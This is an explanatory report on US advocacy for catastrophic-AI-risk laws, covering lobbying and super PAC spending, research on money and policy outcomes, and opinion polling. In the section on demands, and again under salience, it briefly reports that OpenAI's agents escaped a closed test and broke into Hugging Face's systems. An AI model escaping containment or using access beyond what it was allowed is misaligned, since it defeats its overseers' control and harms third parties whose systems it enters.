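# Influence without money: public opinion, expert credibility and alliances in the campaign for laws on catastrophic AI risk

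## Who the advocates are, what they want, and how large the spending gap is

Catastrophic-risk advocates are groups and individuals who want binding laws against AI harms on the scale of mass death or the loss of human control over AI systems. Many of their organisations are only a few years old. They work mostly in the United States, where most frontier developers are based. These are the companies that train the most capable models, and statutes usually identify them by computing power or revenue. The AI industry has had much more money for influencing legislators, and the advocates have tried to make up the difference with public support, the backing of well-known scientists, press coverage and allies in other movements. By the congressional elections of November 2026, the gap in election spending had closed, but the industry still spent more on lobbying.

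### The groups

Research and policy nonprofits write reports, draft bill text and brief legislators' staff. Americans for Responsible Innovation, founded in 2023, is one of the larger ones. It aims to win bipartisan support in Congress for AI safety legislation, according to Longterm Wiki's *Americans for Responsible Innovation*. The Center for AI Policy lobbied on catastrophic risk with a much smaller budget. Another nonprofit, Encode, has backed AI safety bills.

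Campaign groups address the public first. PauseAI protests for an international halt to training more powerful AI systems. ControlAI wants governments to ban superintelligence, AI that far exceeds people at nearly every mental task. The Future of Life Institute organised an open letter in 2023 to seek a six-month pause. The Alliance for Secure AI Action campaigns in public but also lobbies Congress.

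Political committees spend money on elections. The main one on the advocates' side is Public First, a network led by two former members of Congress, the Democrat Brad Carson and the Republican Chris Stewart. It consists of a nonprofit called Public First Action and three super PACs, including the bipartisan Public First PAC. Carson is also president of Americans for Responsible Innovation, so the types of group overlap a good deal.

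### What they ask for

The demands range from documentation requirements to bans. A safety plan describes how a frontier developer tests its models for dangerous abilities and what it will do if it finds them. In an audit, outsiders check that the company keeps to the plan. Incident reporting requires the company to tell a government agency when something goes badly wrong. Infobae's *OpenAI, Anthropic y Nvidia gastaron USD 7,5 millones en lobby en Washington* (2026) reports that in July 2026 OpenAI's agents got out of a closed test and into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. A reporting law would cover such events. Emergency powers go further and would let an official order a company to withdraw a model or stop a training run. The most far-reaching demand is a pause or ban on superintelligence. Someone who supports safety plans may oppose a ban, so a coalition formed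 around safety plans may not support one.

In Washington the advocates mostly lobby for their milder proposals. *Lobbying Report* (2026), a federal disclosure that Jeffrey Starr signed in July, names its subject as "extreme risks to public safety from uncontrolled superintelligence". The bills under that heading deal with risk evaluation, incident reporting and whistleblower protection. Judging by their titles, none of the bills is a ban or a pause. The lobbyists also sought money for research on AI alignment and control, and a permanent legal basis for the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a federal body that tests models. The Alliance for Secure AI Action's *Lobbying Report* (2026) lists a different mix of bills, including several on AI chips, one on AI's effects on jobs and one on chatbots and minors.

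### How a bill becomes law, and where it can stop

After a member of the House or Senate introduces a federal bill, it goes to a committee, whose chair decides whether it gets a hearing and a vote. Most bills end there, without anyone having to vote against them. If the committee approves the bill, the chamber's leaders decide whether the full chamber will consider it. The House passes bills by simple majority. In the Senate, a minority can prolong debate, and ending it takes 60 of the 100 votes, so in practice most bills need 60. Both chambers have to pass the same text. The president can still veto it, and overriding a veto takes a two-thirds vote in each chamber. Bills that have not become law when the two-year Congress ends lapse, and their sponsors have to reintroduce them.

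A veto point is any stage at which one actor can stop a bill, and a bill that fails at any of them leaves the status quo in place. If a bill has a 70% chance of passing each of five veto points, and the chances are independent, it becomes law only about 17% of the time. (Real chances are not independent, since a popular bill tends to do well everywhere, but more veto points still make a bill less likely to pass.) By October 2026 members of the current Congress had introduced at least 99 bills on AI, about half of them meant to reduce harms, according to an American Action Forum count cited in *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists* (2026), by the Project On Government Oversight (POGO), a Washington watchdog. After the election the spokesman for Leading the Future, the industry's main super PAC, reminded his opponents that AI regulation "cannot pass without 60 votes in the Senate",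 NDTV Profit reported.

Sponsors can get round some of this by adding a measure to the defence authorization act, which Congress passes every year. A measure with too little support to pass alone can become law that way. Both lobbying reports above include that act.

State legislatures follow the same outline, with a governor in place of the president and generally no 60-vote hurdle, which is one reason advocates have put so much work into them. Congress can undo that work through preemption, in which a federal law overrides state laws on the same matter. Under a milder version, floor preemption, the federal law sets a minimum and stricter state laws survive. In late 2025 Build American AI, the advocacy arm of Leading the Future, announced a $10 million campaign for a federal framework that would override stricter state laws, according to Gizmodo's *There’s an AI Industry Civil War Brewing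 in D.C*. The industry would have to get such a bill past every veto point, and advocates could stop it at any one of them.

### Lobbying

Much of lobbying consists of helping lawmakers who already agree with the lobbyist, by supplying research, draft text and counts of likely votes. Political scientists call this help a legislative subsidy. *Capitol Hill Climbing* (cainhillier, 2026) explains that outright kickbacks are effectively illegal, so lobbyists are valuable for knowing which offices are receptive and giving them something they can use. Groups with more money can hire more lobbyists, and better-connected ones. According to cainhillier, 73% of Meta's in-house lobbyists used to work on Capitol Hill. Advocates hire insiders too. Two of the seven lobbyists listed in Starr's filing are former congressmen, one of them Chris Stewart of Public First.

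Organisations that lobby the federal government must disclose their spending every quarter. Issue One's *Lobbying Disclosures Reveal Big Tech Spends More Than $230,000 per Day* (2026) reports that eleven large technology, social media and AI companies and their trade associations spent $41.8 million in the first half of 2026, about 10% more than a year earlier. Between April and June, six of those companies paid for 324 lobbyists, about three for every five voting members of Congress. Gold's *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust* (2026) reports that Meta again spent the most of any large technology firm in the third quarter. The AI developers spend less than Meta or Alphabet, but their totals are rising fast. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, spent more in the first half of 2026 than in all of 2025, according to Axios' *Anthropic ramps up lobbying spending amid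 AI policy fights* (2026).

The advocates' figures are older and less complete. Americans for Responsible Innovation spent $2.81 million between April 2024 and January 2026, according to Legis1, a site that tracks lobbying disclosures, though Longterm Wiki lists a total of $2.1 million. The Center for AI Policy spent $483,720 from December 2023 to early 2025, according to Legis1.

| Organisation | Period | Disclosed federal lobbying | Source |
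|---|---|---|---|
| Meta | July–September 2026 | $5.9 million | Gold |
| Alphabet | April–June 2026 | $5.3 million | Issue One |
| Nvidia | July–September 2026 | $2.15 million | Infobae |
| Anthropic | July–September 2026 | $2.11 million | Infobae |
| OpenAI | July–September 2026 | $1.53 million | Infobae |
| Americans for Responsible Innovation | April 2024–January 2026 | $2.81 million | Legis1 |
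| Center for AI Policy | December 2023–March 2025 | $0.48 million | Legis1 |

POGO puts the combined third-quarter spending of OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia at about $7.5 million, while their amounts in the table add up to $5.79 million. Infobae attributes the difference to accounting, because Nvidia reports under a definition in the tax code and the other two under the lobbying statute. The different definitions make the companies hard to compare, but they don't explain the $1.7 million gap. POGO may have added fees that outside lobbying firms report separately. Spending is clearly rising in any case, since by POGO's count the three companies spent 61% more than in the same quarter of 2025.

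The larger total for Americans for Responsible Innovation covers seven quarters and averages about $400,000 a quarter. Anthropic now spends roughly five times that per quarter, Meta about fifteen times, and the companies and associations in Issue One's set together about fifty times. The group's own filing for the third quarter of 2024, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2024), reports lobbying expenses of $230,000, which is what Issue One's set now spends in a day.

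These ratios are rough because they leave out some advocacy groups and because some filings are hard to classify. For example, the Open Philanthropy Action Fund, linked to a large funder of AI safety work, disclosed two payments of $110,000 to a lobbying firm for the second quarter of 2026 without naming a subject, according to Legis1. Still, closing the gap would take dozens of missing groups the size of Americans for Responsible Innovation.

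A more serious difficulty is that the companies lobby on many things besides catastrophic risk, including copyright, export controls and who pays for data centres' electricity. Bloomberg Government's *AI Companies Spend Record Amount on Lobbying* (2026) counts only AI-related work and still finds almost $130 million in payments to Washington lobbyists in 2025. Public Citizen's *Generative Influence* found that 3,570 federal lobbyists, 26% of the total, worked on AI that year, up from 11% in 2020, though most of them also worked on other subjects. The companies' aims differ too. Anthropic lobbies on AI safety standards and favours more regulation than most of its competitors do. The disclosures therefore show who can afford to have lobbyists present when legislators write a safety bill, but not how much money is spent opposing any particular one.

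### Elections

The rules for election money depend on the type of organization handling it. An ordinary political action committee, or PAC, can give a candidate at most $5,000 per election. A super PAC may raise and spend unlimited sums, so long as it gives nothing to candidates, does not coordinate with them and discloses its donors. A 501(c)(4), named after a section of the tax code, is a "social welfare" nonprofit that may put a minority of its effort into elections and need not disclose its donors. It can also pass money on to a super PAC, and the public then sees the nonprofit's name instead of the donor's.

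Leading the Future started in August 2025 with a plan to spend more than $100 million. Its backers include the investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and it works partly through two affiliated committees, Think Big and American Mission. It copies the method of the cryptocurrency industry's 2024 campaign. danieleth's *Public First changes the AI Super PAC Landscape* explains that the advertisements address whatever voters already care about and leave AI out, because the aim is to warn other politicians against opposing the industry. The group's first target was Alex Bores, a New York legislator who had written a state AI safety bill and was running for Congress. According to itbb's *The Influence Machine*, the advertisements against him were about immigration enforcement and his old job at Palantir, a data-analysis company.

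Public First followed in November 2025, when its organisers hoped to raise about $50 million. It remained far behind for some months. Itbb's snapshot from May 2026 shows Think Big spending more than $4.4 million against Bores and Public First Action spending about $600,000 for him. By the end of June Public First Action had raised more than $80 million, including $20 million within ten days, according to Axios' *AI safeguards group Public First Action says it has raised $80 million* (2026), which relies on the group's own statement. Its organisers credited a backlash against the industry's attacks on candidates. Public First eventually spent $15 million on the Bores primary, compared with the other side's $8 million, but Bores lost.

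Over the whole campaign, Public First spent more than $63 million by its own count, and Leading the Future spent at least $54 million, NDTV Profit reported after the vote. Because the first figure is self-reported and the second is a minimum, they don't establish that the advocates' side outspent the industry's, but the gap had closed. Leading the Future had begun the campaign by announcing $140 million in commitments, but it did not receive all of that money. Brockman dropped a planned second gift of $25 million after OpenAI employees protested, and another large donor, Ron Conway, said he would not give again. Neither network was the year's biggest spender. The crypto industry's super PAC, Fairshake, spent $166 million, and Elon Musk alone spent more than $445 million.

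Much of Public First's money, however, comes from the AI industry. Anthropic gave it $20 million early in 2026, and Scripps News later attributed half of the $80 million to the company. Anthropic's co-founder Dario Amodei is also a funder. The rest is hard to trace because Public First Action is a 501(c)(4), which does not have to name its donors. Transformer's *AI safety PACs should be more transparent about who's funding them* criticises it for passing those donors' money to super PACs. According to itbb, Anthropic stipulated that its $20 million could not go towards influencing federal elections. The stipulation probably matters less than it seems, because the gift can pay for Public First's other work and free the rest of its funds for campaigns.

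Part of the money opposing the industry's spending therefore also comes from the industry. Public First campaigns for transparency, safeguards and oversight, all of which a frontier developer can accept. Some critics of Anthropic suspect that it wants rules that would burden newer competitors. Even if they are wrong, it is doubtful that a fund so dependent on a frontier developer would ever campaign for a ban on superintelligence. PauseAI and ControlAI therefore face about as wide a gap in election spending as they did in 2025.

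The advocates have to rely on assets other than money in lobbying, and also in elections when they pursue their stronger demands. Majorities support them in the polls, though these count for little without salience, the weight voters give an issue when choosing candidates. They also have the credibility of scientists and the attention of the press. Unions, artists, parents and opponents of data centres are allies on some questions. The advocates have supporters in both parties too, but could lose this advantage if the issue divides along party lines (partisan sorting). The test of each asset is whether it has helped to pass a binding law or defeat one the advocates opposed.

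## What research finds about money and policy outcomes

How much the advocates need public support, credible experts and allies depends on how much the industry's money affects policy. Political scientists have looked for such an effect for decades and often found none. More recent studies have been more likely to find one, particularly where lobbyists are trying to stop a bill.

Many older studies compared campaign contributions with legislators' votes. This is a poor test because donors tend to give to politicians who already agree with them, and because researchers usually looked at only one or a few bills, often well-known ones. Five political scientists tried to do better by drawing a random sample of the issues lobbyists work on. The conference paper *Does Money Buy Power?* (Leech, Baumgartner and colleagues, 2007) gave early results, and the book *Lobbying and Policy Change* (Baumgartner,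 Berry and colleagues, 2009) presented the full study.

### Ninety-eight issues in Washington

The team drew organisations at random from federal lobbying disclosures, where the most active organisations appear most often. They asked a lobbyist at each one which federal issue he or she had worked on most recently, which produced 98 issues from 1999 to 2002. Some were famous, such as permanent normal trade relations with China, and others were obscure, such as the rates the government pays for clinical social workers in nursing homes. In more than 300 interviews, the researchers asked who else had played a major part, and identified about 1,200 organisations and more than 900 government officials. They sorted these into 214 "sides", each made up of everyone who wanted the same outcome on an issue, whether or not they worked together.

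The researchers followed each issue for about four years and recorded whether each participant got all, part or none of what it wanted. A group that opposed any change counted as getting all it wanted if nothing changed. They compared these scores with each group's lobbying spending, campaign contributions, assets, membership and number of lobbyists who had recently left government.

The correlations in the conference paper between a group's resources and whether it won run from −0.09, for number of members, to +0.08, for being a business. A correlation can lie between −1 and +1, and at zero, knowing a group's resources wouldn't help anyone guess whether it won. The correlations for measures of money fall between −0.05 and +0.07. The book's manuscript has slightly different figures, from −0.04 to +0.08.

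Squaring each correlation here gives the share of the variation that the measure accounts for, which is always below 1%. According to the publisher's summary of *Lobbying and Policy Change*, resources explain less than 5% of the difference between successful and unsuccessful efforts. This higher limit probably covers several resources combined.

Groups rarely lobby alone, so a single group's budget may be the wrong measure. The researchers instead added up the resources on each side and checked how often the side with more got its way.

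| Resource | How often the side with more of it won | Issues compared |
|---|---|---|
| Finances of associations | 55% | 64 |
| Lobbyists recently in government | 55% | 40 |
| Lobbying spending | 52% | 64 |
| Finances of businesses | 48% | 37 |
| Campaign contributions | 47% | 64 |

The figures range from 45% to 56%, but the lowest and highest are both for allies in government. Baumgartner and colleagues call the result fifty-fifty. They write that if money bought influence, the split should be closer to 80/20, or at least 60/40.

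The sample is too small to settle the second of those. With 64 issues, the margin of error is about 12 percentage points, so the true figure behind the 52% for lobbying spending could plausibly be anywhere from 40% to 64%. It is very unlikely that the bigger spender wins four times out of five, but it could win three times out of five, which would be a considerable advantage over a few dozen bills.

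Lobbies with many allies or good connections sometimes lose. In 1999 telephone companies set out to abolish a 3% tax on phone bills that dated from the Spanish-American War. They had the support of nearly 100 groups, including consumer organisations, and no organised opponents. The House passed their bill in May 2000 with only two votes against. But the Senate's leaders had other priorities, and the session ended before the bill could pass. By the next session the budget surplus had gone, and the bill died in committee. Over the same period the banks, one of the best-connected lobbies in Washington, repeatedly failed to stop credit unions from expanding. Credit unions are nonprofit lenders that had a friendly, small-town image and a federal regulator's support.

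### Why spending and winning can come apart

The authors don't conclude that money is useless. They give several reasons why its effects might not show up in their figures.

One explanation is that rich and poor groups often share a side. The phone companies paid for the whole campaign against the tax, and the consumer groups were its public face. Since everyone on a side gets the same outcome, a poor group with rich allies wins as often as they do. The correlation between a group's resources and its allies' is only 0.05 to 0.31, depending on the measure. This helps to explain the low correlations for individual groups, but not the table above, which already includes the allies' money.

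Lobbying is also competitive. Groups spend more when a fight is close, and when one side mobilises, the other usually responds. The correlation between the resources of opposing sides was 0.44 on issues where policy stayed the same and 0.40 where it changed. One side had a large advantage on only 19 issues, so the study provides little evidence about lopsided fights.

The third reason is that existing law reflects earlier lobbying victories. At the time of the study, American students borrowed from private banks that charged fees, while the federal government guaranteed repayment. The banks had lobbied for that arrangement and wanted to keep it. A study that begins in 1999 treats it as the starting point rather than as a win for the banks. AI companies have reached a favorable starting point more easily, because a new technology usually has few laws of its own. A company that opposes regulation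 therefore begins with roughly the status quo it wants.

The biggest statistical problem is the habit of spending where the fight is close. In a hypothetical example, an industry faces 100 issues. On 60 of them nobody threatens its interests, so it spends little and wins. On the other 40 the threat is serious, and it spends heavily. It wins 70% of these, but would have won only 40% without spending.

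| Hypothetical issues | Number | Spending | Wins | Wins without heavy spending |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unthreatened | 60 | Low | 60 | 60 |
| Threatened | 40 | High | 28 | 16 |
| All | 100 | | 88 | 76 |

The money raised the industry's chances of winning by 30 percentage points on every issue where it was used, and brought in 12 extra wins. But to a researcher who sees only the spending and the results, it looks wasted or even harmful, because the industry won every time it spent little and 70% of the time it spent a lot. The correlation between heavy spending and winning is about −0.45.

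If the industry won only 70% of its unthreatened issues, its success rate would be the same whether it spent a lot or a little. The correlation between spending and success would then be zero instead of negative, which is close to what Baumgartner and colleagues found. The money would still have bought 12 wins.

This is a selection problem, since the industry chooses to spend on the hard cases. Looking only at threatened issues doesn't solve it. The researcher would also need some threatened issues that the industry left alone for reasons unrelated to its chances of winning, and this example has none.

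Selection can also make a correlation exaggerate lobbyists' influence, because lobbyists prefer to work on bills that might succeed, and some of those bills would have passed anyway. The hypothetical therefore shows that a correlation near zero is compatible with a large effect, but it is not evidence that the effect exists.

There is some evidence that lobbyists do concentrate on hard cases. McKay (2013), in *For lobbyists, money doesn't buy policy*, used a survey of nearly 800 lobbyists who discussed 77 issues. Like the larger team, she found that an organisation's income, membership and political action committee receipts did not predict success. Business lobbyists did no better than public-interest lobbyists, though they thought they did.

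However, lawyers and lobbyists from outside firms were less likely than others to win. McKay suggests this is because organisations bring in more experienced people when success looks harder. She also found that two things money can help with were associated with lobbyists' success: having former colleagues in Congress or the White House, and working in several venues, such as Congress, the agencies and the courts.

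### Where lobbying does change outcomes

In a later chapter, Baumgartner and colleagues do find an effect of money when they measure each side's resources relative to its opponents' and separate defenders of the status quo from challengers. Between the 20th and 80th percentiles of relative resources, holding other factors constant, the estimated chance of success over two years rises from 76% to 94% for defenders and from 17% to 32% for challengers. After four years, the effect is weaker for defenders and undetectable for challengers, so extra money may affect how soon challengers win change more than whether they ever win it.

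The 19 lopsided issues partly fit this pattern. When the defenders had the large advantage, the status quo survived on six of seven issues, compared with 58 of all 98. When the challengers had it, policy changed on five of twelve. The study treats this as a sign that the richer side tends to win, but policy changed on 40 of all 98 issues, which is almost the same rate. A large advantage therefore seems to have helped only the defenders, though the numbers are far too small to be sure.

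Garlick, Junk and Brown (2025) review the newer research in *How Lobbying Matters* and write that the gap between public suspicion of lobbying and the evidence for its influence "has closed within the last decade". They credit better data, attention to more venues and statistical methods that try to separate cause from correlation. According to their review, lobbying works in three ways: lobbyists exchange money for access and influence, give officials information that changes their positions, and mobilise citizens or build coalitions.

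Catastrophic-risk advocates are attempting the last of these, so the review is partly encouraging for them. It also leaves much unsettled. Garlick's *Behind closed doors*, in slides from March 2026, still includes the line "we know little about how [interest groups] influence legislation".

Researchers studying Congress often can't tell which groups supported or opposed a bill, but Colorado, Nebraska and Wisconsin require groups to report their positions. In *Does Lobbying Affect Bill Advancement?*, Butler and Miller (2022) compared these positions with what happened to the bills. Lobbying, especially against a bill, predicted the outcome. It strongly predicted which bills reached the agenda, but it did not appear to win over members of the committees that handled them.

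This makes sense, since most bills die in committee without a vote, and a study of votes will miss whatever lobbyists did there. A lobbyist whom Leech and colleagues interviewed described something similar with one of his allies in Congress. The ally voted the way the lobbyist wanted, so his voting record would show a loyal supporter, but he "did not twist arms". According to the lobbyist, the ally was hoping to raise money from business, especially high-tech companies, and didn't want to lead the fight.

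Butler and Miller measure lobbying, not money, and they show that it predicts outcomes, not that it causes them. Bills that attract opponents may have other weaknesses. But selection probably makes opposition look less effective than it is and support look more effective, because opponents have little reason to lobby against a bill that has no chance, while supporters tend to pick bills that are already doing well. If opposition is still the better predictor, selection alone can't easily explain it.

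The economist Kyle Meng and a co-author estimated in *Nature Climate Change* that lobbying cut the Waxman-Markey climate bill's chances of becoming law from 55% to 42%, according to Big Think's *Study quantifies the effects of political lobbying on climate policy*. The bill, formally the American Clean Energy and Security Act of 2009, would have limited greenhouse gas emissions and let companies trade emission permits. It passed the House but never reached the Senate floor. Companies lobbied on both sides, and those that expected to lose from the bill were more effective than those that expected to gain. The researchers weren't sure why.

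A fall of 13 percentage points is a large effect, but the bill would have had a 45% chance of failing with no lobbying at all, so lobbying doesn't explain most of its difficulties. The finding also comes from only one bill, whose costs fell heavily on particular companies. AI safety bills share this feature, because their duties fall on a few frontier developers while the benefits are spread over everyone.

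Companies can also get much of what they want from a bill that passes. *How Do Lobbyists Influence Bills in State Legislatures?* describes "constructive lobbying", in which a group that dislikes a bill offers the sponsor information or financial help and supports a modified version. If the changes remove the part the group disliked most, a study that records only whether the bill passed will count this as a defeat for the group. Baumgartner and colleagues' three-point scale is better because it allows for partial wins, but it doesn't measure how much of the original bill survived. For both reasons, studies of whether bills pass probably understate what lobbying achieves.

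### What an outspent side can expect

A side with less money than its opponents should expect to do much better at blocking bills than at passing them. In the estimates above, defenders of the status quo at the 20th percentile of relative resources succeeded about three times in four over two years, while challengers at the 80th percentile succeeded only about one time in three. Whether a group is defending or challenging the status quo therefore matters more than whether it has the bigger budget. Catastrophic-risk advocates are challengers when they ask for safety plans or emergency powers. When the industry asks Congress to override state laws, it becomes the challenger, and the advocates have the easier task of defending those laws.

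These estimates may be too optimistic for the AI case. Most of the opposing sides in the sample had roughly equal resources, whereas the industry outspends Americans for Responsible Innovation on lobbying by about fifty to one. Few of the 98 issues provide much evidence about a gap that large. The interviews also ended in 2002, years before super PACs existed. The study's measure of campaign money covers contributions to candidates and parties, so it would miss spending by a committee that attacks one legislator to frighten the rest. It would also miss a bill that was never introduced because its likely sponsor feared being attacked next.

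However, comparing one advocacy group with a whole industry exaggerates the gap in resources on any particular bill. ACT UP, one of the campaigners in the dispute over generic AIDS drugs for Africa, had no lobbyists and, by its own account, no paid staff. Its main opponent, the drug companies' trade association, was one of the richest lobbies in the sample. But ACT UP had many allies and the trade association had few, and the gap was far smaller once Baumgartner and colleagues added up each side's resources. Allies such as unions, or an AI company that wants the same bill, can narrow the gap for AI safety advocates in the same way.

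The campaigners won that dispute because they had an ally in government. After Congress dropped their provision from a trade bill, President Clinton put it into effect by executive order. Throughout the study, the president's position made more difference than money. When the administration pushed for change, the estimated chance that defenders would keep the status quo for two years fell from 88% to 29%. When the administration defended the status quo, the challengers' chance of success fell from 24% to 6%. An outspent group may well win if the White House supports it, but a group will probably fail to change anything, however much money it raises, if the White House opposes it.

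Extra money should still be worth more to the advocates than to the industry. Meng and his co-author found diminishing returns to lobbying, whether a company expected to gain or lose. If this holds for nonprofits, the first few lobbyists a small group hires will achieve more than the same number added to the industry's hundreds. Meng also suggested a cheaper way to deal with opposition. Waxman-Markey would have given some companies free permits, and he thinks its sponsors could have weakened the lobbying against it by giving those permits to the companies that expected to lose most.

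Citizen groups in the sample also had some success against business. Business won nine of the eleven issues on which it faced labour unions, but when it faced citizen groups together with unions or professional associations, it won nine and lost seven. The numbers are small, but they suggest that a broad coalition can win almost as often as business. A large membership seems to have helped little. Groups with more members were, if anything, slightly less likely to get what they wanted, and the side with more members won only 53% of the time. Membership is not a measure of public opinion, however, because an issue can have majority support without many organised members behind it.

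## What polling majorities show and what they leave out

Most Americans want AI developed more cautiously and under stricter rules. Pollsters have found this repeatedly, using different questions and samples, and the majorities are often large. But people who hold this opinion may not care much about it, and they may disagree about which laws would achieve what they want. Political scientists also disagree about how often legislators do what majorities want.

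### The main polls

Advocates often cite a 2025 survey by Gallup and the Special Competitive Studies Project, a nonprofit focused on American competitiveness in technology. Vigers and Lall report in *Americans Prioritize AI Safety and Data Security* that 80% of adults chose safety rules over faster development. In the same survey, 79% said it was important for the United States to have more advanced AI than other countries, which means many people who want American leadership still put safety rules first.

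Several pollsters returned to the subject in the weeks before the 2026 midterms. WSHU's *AI safety, data centers emerge as issues for voters, poll finds* covers a Quinnipiac University poll about candidates. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) presents a survey by AP-NORC, a research centre run by the Associated Press and the University of Chicago's polling organisation. CNA carried a Reuters/Ipsos poll about risks to workers and to humanity. The Pulse of NH's *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers* reports a poll by ABC News, the Washington Post and Ipsos in which people rated five possible harms.

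| Poll | Date | Sample | Question, paraphrased | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gallup | 2025 | US adults | Should the government maintain rules for AI safety and data security even if AI develops more slowly, or develop AI as quickly as possible even if that means fewer rules? | 80% rules, 9% speed, 11% unsure |
| Quinnipiac | September 2026 | Voters | Would you be more likely to vote for a candidate who supports stricter guardrails on AI? | Nearly three-quarters yes |
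| AP-NORC | 24–28 September 2026 | 2,140 adults | Is AI in the US developing too fast, too slowly or at about the right pace? | 64% too fast, 8% too slowly |
| Reuters/Ipsos | 30 September–5 October 2026 | 3,526 registered voters | Could AI get out of control and risk the future of humankind? | 62% yes |
| ABC/Post/Ipsos | 9–13 October 2026 | 2,545 adults | How high is the risk of human extinction from the growth of AI? | 33% high risk |

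In the AP-NORC survey, about eight in ten adults also called keeping AI under human control an extremely or very important priority for the government, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026). Nearly as many said the same of protecting workers, compared with about half for promoting innovation and slightly fewer for competing with China. Majorities of both parties want human control and protection for workers.

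### Support and salience

Polls like these mostly measure direction, meaning which side people take. Salience is harder to measure and has behaved differently. The 62% who told Reuters/Ipsos that AI could get out of control is roughly the same share as in August 2025, even though AI agents had since broken into Hugging Face and the heads of leading AI companies had called for slower development. The poll was able to detect changes in opinion, since the share who opposed letting AI choose targets for military strikes rose from 49% to 57% over the same period.

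The share of Americans naming AI as a priority rose from 7% to 21% in Navigator's surveys. The news seems to have made people who were already worried care more, without making many others worried. If so, advocates have more to gain from getting the two-thirds of the public who are already worried to vote based on the issue than from persuading the remaining third.

General feelings about AI are less stable than views on policy. Navigator Research's *Americans Are Divided on AI but Few Approve of Trump’s Handling* (2026) reports that 42% viewed AI favourably and 51% unfavourably in September, but by early October 46% viewed it favourably and 45% unfavourably. An advocate who relied on AI's unpopularity would have lost that advantage within a month.

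AI also remains a low priority for most voters. Only 3% of voters in an NBC News poll in October named AI data centres as the most important issue facing the country, according to Reason's *It was a data center election after all* (2026). Reason notes that this is still a rapid rise, because hardly anyone would have given that answer in 2024.

Legislators have good reason to pay attention to salience. Suppose 70% of voters in a district favour an AI safety bill and 30% oppose it. If 3% of the supporters and 10% of the opponents would change their vote over it, a legislator who backs the bill gains the votes of 2.1% of the electorate and loses those of 3%. Backing the bill would therefore hurt the legislator's chances of re-election, even though most voters favour it.

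In the Quinnipiac poll, nearly three-quarters of voters said they would be more likely to support a candidate who favoured AI guardrails. But the pollsters didn't ask voters to weigh AI against prices, immigration or the candidate's party. Someone can truthfully say that a position makes a candidate more attractive and still vote for the opponent, so the result doesn't show how many votes the issue would change.

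Extinction ranks low even among worries about AI. In the ABC/Post/Ipsos poll, 73% saw a high risk that AI would hack secure computer systems, 65% that it would eliminate many jobs, 62% that people would lose the ability to make their own decisions, and 54% that economic inequality would grow. Extinction came last, at 33%. A third of the public is a large share for such an alarming belief, but it isn't a majority, and these people may not expect the danger soon.

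Hacking by AI agents, the first item on that list, is more useful to advocates because it is both a widespread worry and a recent example of developers losing control of their systems. An incident-reporting law would therefore appeal to many people who never think about extinction. A ban on superintelligence is harder to justify to them.

### What the exit polls measured

Exit polls survey people who have just voted or who voted early, so they come closer to measuring salience. In CNN's exit poll in November 2026, 23% of voters called AI and data centres crucial to their vote and 33% called them a major factor. The combined 56% is far above NBC's 3%.

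Most of the difference comes from how the questions were asked. NBC's respondents could name only one issue, while exit-poll respondents could rate any number of issues as crucial or major. Corruption and the cost of living each got one of those ratings from about nine in ten respondents. By this measure, a majority of voters considered AI a serious issue, but it ranked well behind the leading ones.

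CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) similarly reports that over half of voters called AI data centres a major factor. This probably isn't independent confirmation, because one firm, SSRS, ran exit polls for a group of media organisations that included the major television networks, according to The Standard's *Top takeaways from the US midterm elections*.

Neither version shows how many people voted because of catastrophic risk. The pollsters put AI and data centres into one item, which CBS News calls "AI data centers". Voters angry about their electricity bills, builders hoping for work on a new site and people who fear human extinction could all have called the issue crucial, and their answers would not show which side they were on.

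Opinions about data centres and AI overlap, but they can change independently. CBS News found that voters who think AI does more harm than good oppose having a data centre in their community, while those who expect AI to help society are more open to one. However, the Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Opposition to local data centers rises sharply* reports that opposition to a local data centre grew from 49% to 61% between its two 2026 surveys, while views on regulating AI hardly changed. The surveys ran from February to March and from June to July, according to the center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

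Data centres may therefore account for much of the rise in AI's salience. That is consistent with Reason's view that voters object to the centres mainly because they could raise electricity prices. To measure the salience of catastrophic risk, a pollster would have to ask about it separately and make respondents choose between it and other issues.

### How questions change the answers

The 62% in the Reuters/Ipsos poll and the 33% in the ABC/Post/Ipsos poll are compatible, even though the surveys ended eight days apart, because the first question was about what *could* happen and the second was about a *high* risk. Someone who puts the chance of catastrophe at 5% can say yes to the first and no to the second. The 62% are therefore people who don't dismiss the danger, and probably far fewer expect it.

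Wording affected these poll results more than sponsorship did. An advocacy poll worded similarly to the Reuters/Ipsos poll got almost the same result. Guardrails Action, which campaigns for strong AI regulation, and the polling firm Data for Progress surveyed more than 3,000 likely voters in Iowa, Michigan and Ohio. Common Dreams (2026) reports that 60% to 65% in each state agreed that AI could eventually threaten humanity's survival.

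Poll sponsors can have more influence when they choose what to attach to a proposal. In June 2026 the AI Policy Institute, which favours regulation, asked 1,007 likely voters about data centres built with and without AI safety rules. Voters preferred the version with the rules by 74% to 6% (*Opposition to Local Data Centers Falls When AI Safety Guardrails are Attached*, 2026). The same month a polling memo for Climate Power (2026), a clean-energy group, described voters as receptive to data centres that run on wind and solar power. In July, Americans for Responsible Innovation offered 2,202 registered voters a choice between a moratorium on construction and "clear rules", which it defined as transparency, community input and protection against higher bills, and 57% chose the rules (*Data Center National Polling*, 2026).

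Each group found that voters would accept data centres under the condition it was campaigning for. The results may all be accurate. But when ABC/Post/Ipsos asked about a new data centre with no conditions, 72% of respondents opposed having one in their community.

Poll questions that force a trade-off are more informative than questions about whether something is important, because nearly everything sounds important on its own. Majorities have favoured caution on several such questions. Fox News reported in December 2025 that eight in ten registered voters favoured careful development, while two in ten favoured rapid progress to stay ahead of countries like China. In May 2026, 80% of voters put protecting the public ahead of promoting innovation (Balara 2026, *Voters see AI regulation as urgent, rank safeguards ahead of innovation*).

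Stronger arguments about China do change some people's minds. In an older poll by America's New Majority Project, a conservative group, support for developing AI as fast as possible rose by 14 points, to 33%, after respondents considered the threat of China leading in AI, but half still preferred limits. A campaign against a safety bill could use this argument to narrow the majority, but would need a larger effect to reverse it.

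None of these trade-offs involves a loss that respondents would notice. Slower development is abstract to someone who doesn't work in the industry, and the pollsters didn't mention higher prices or lost jobs. Gallup also asked about *maintaining* rules, which makes caution sound like keeping things as they are, although Congress had passed no general law on AI safety. Support would probably fall below 80% if opponents advertised against a particular bill.

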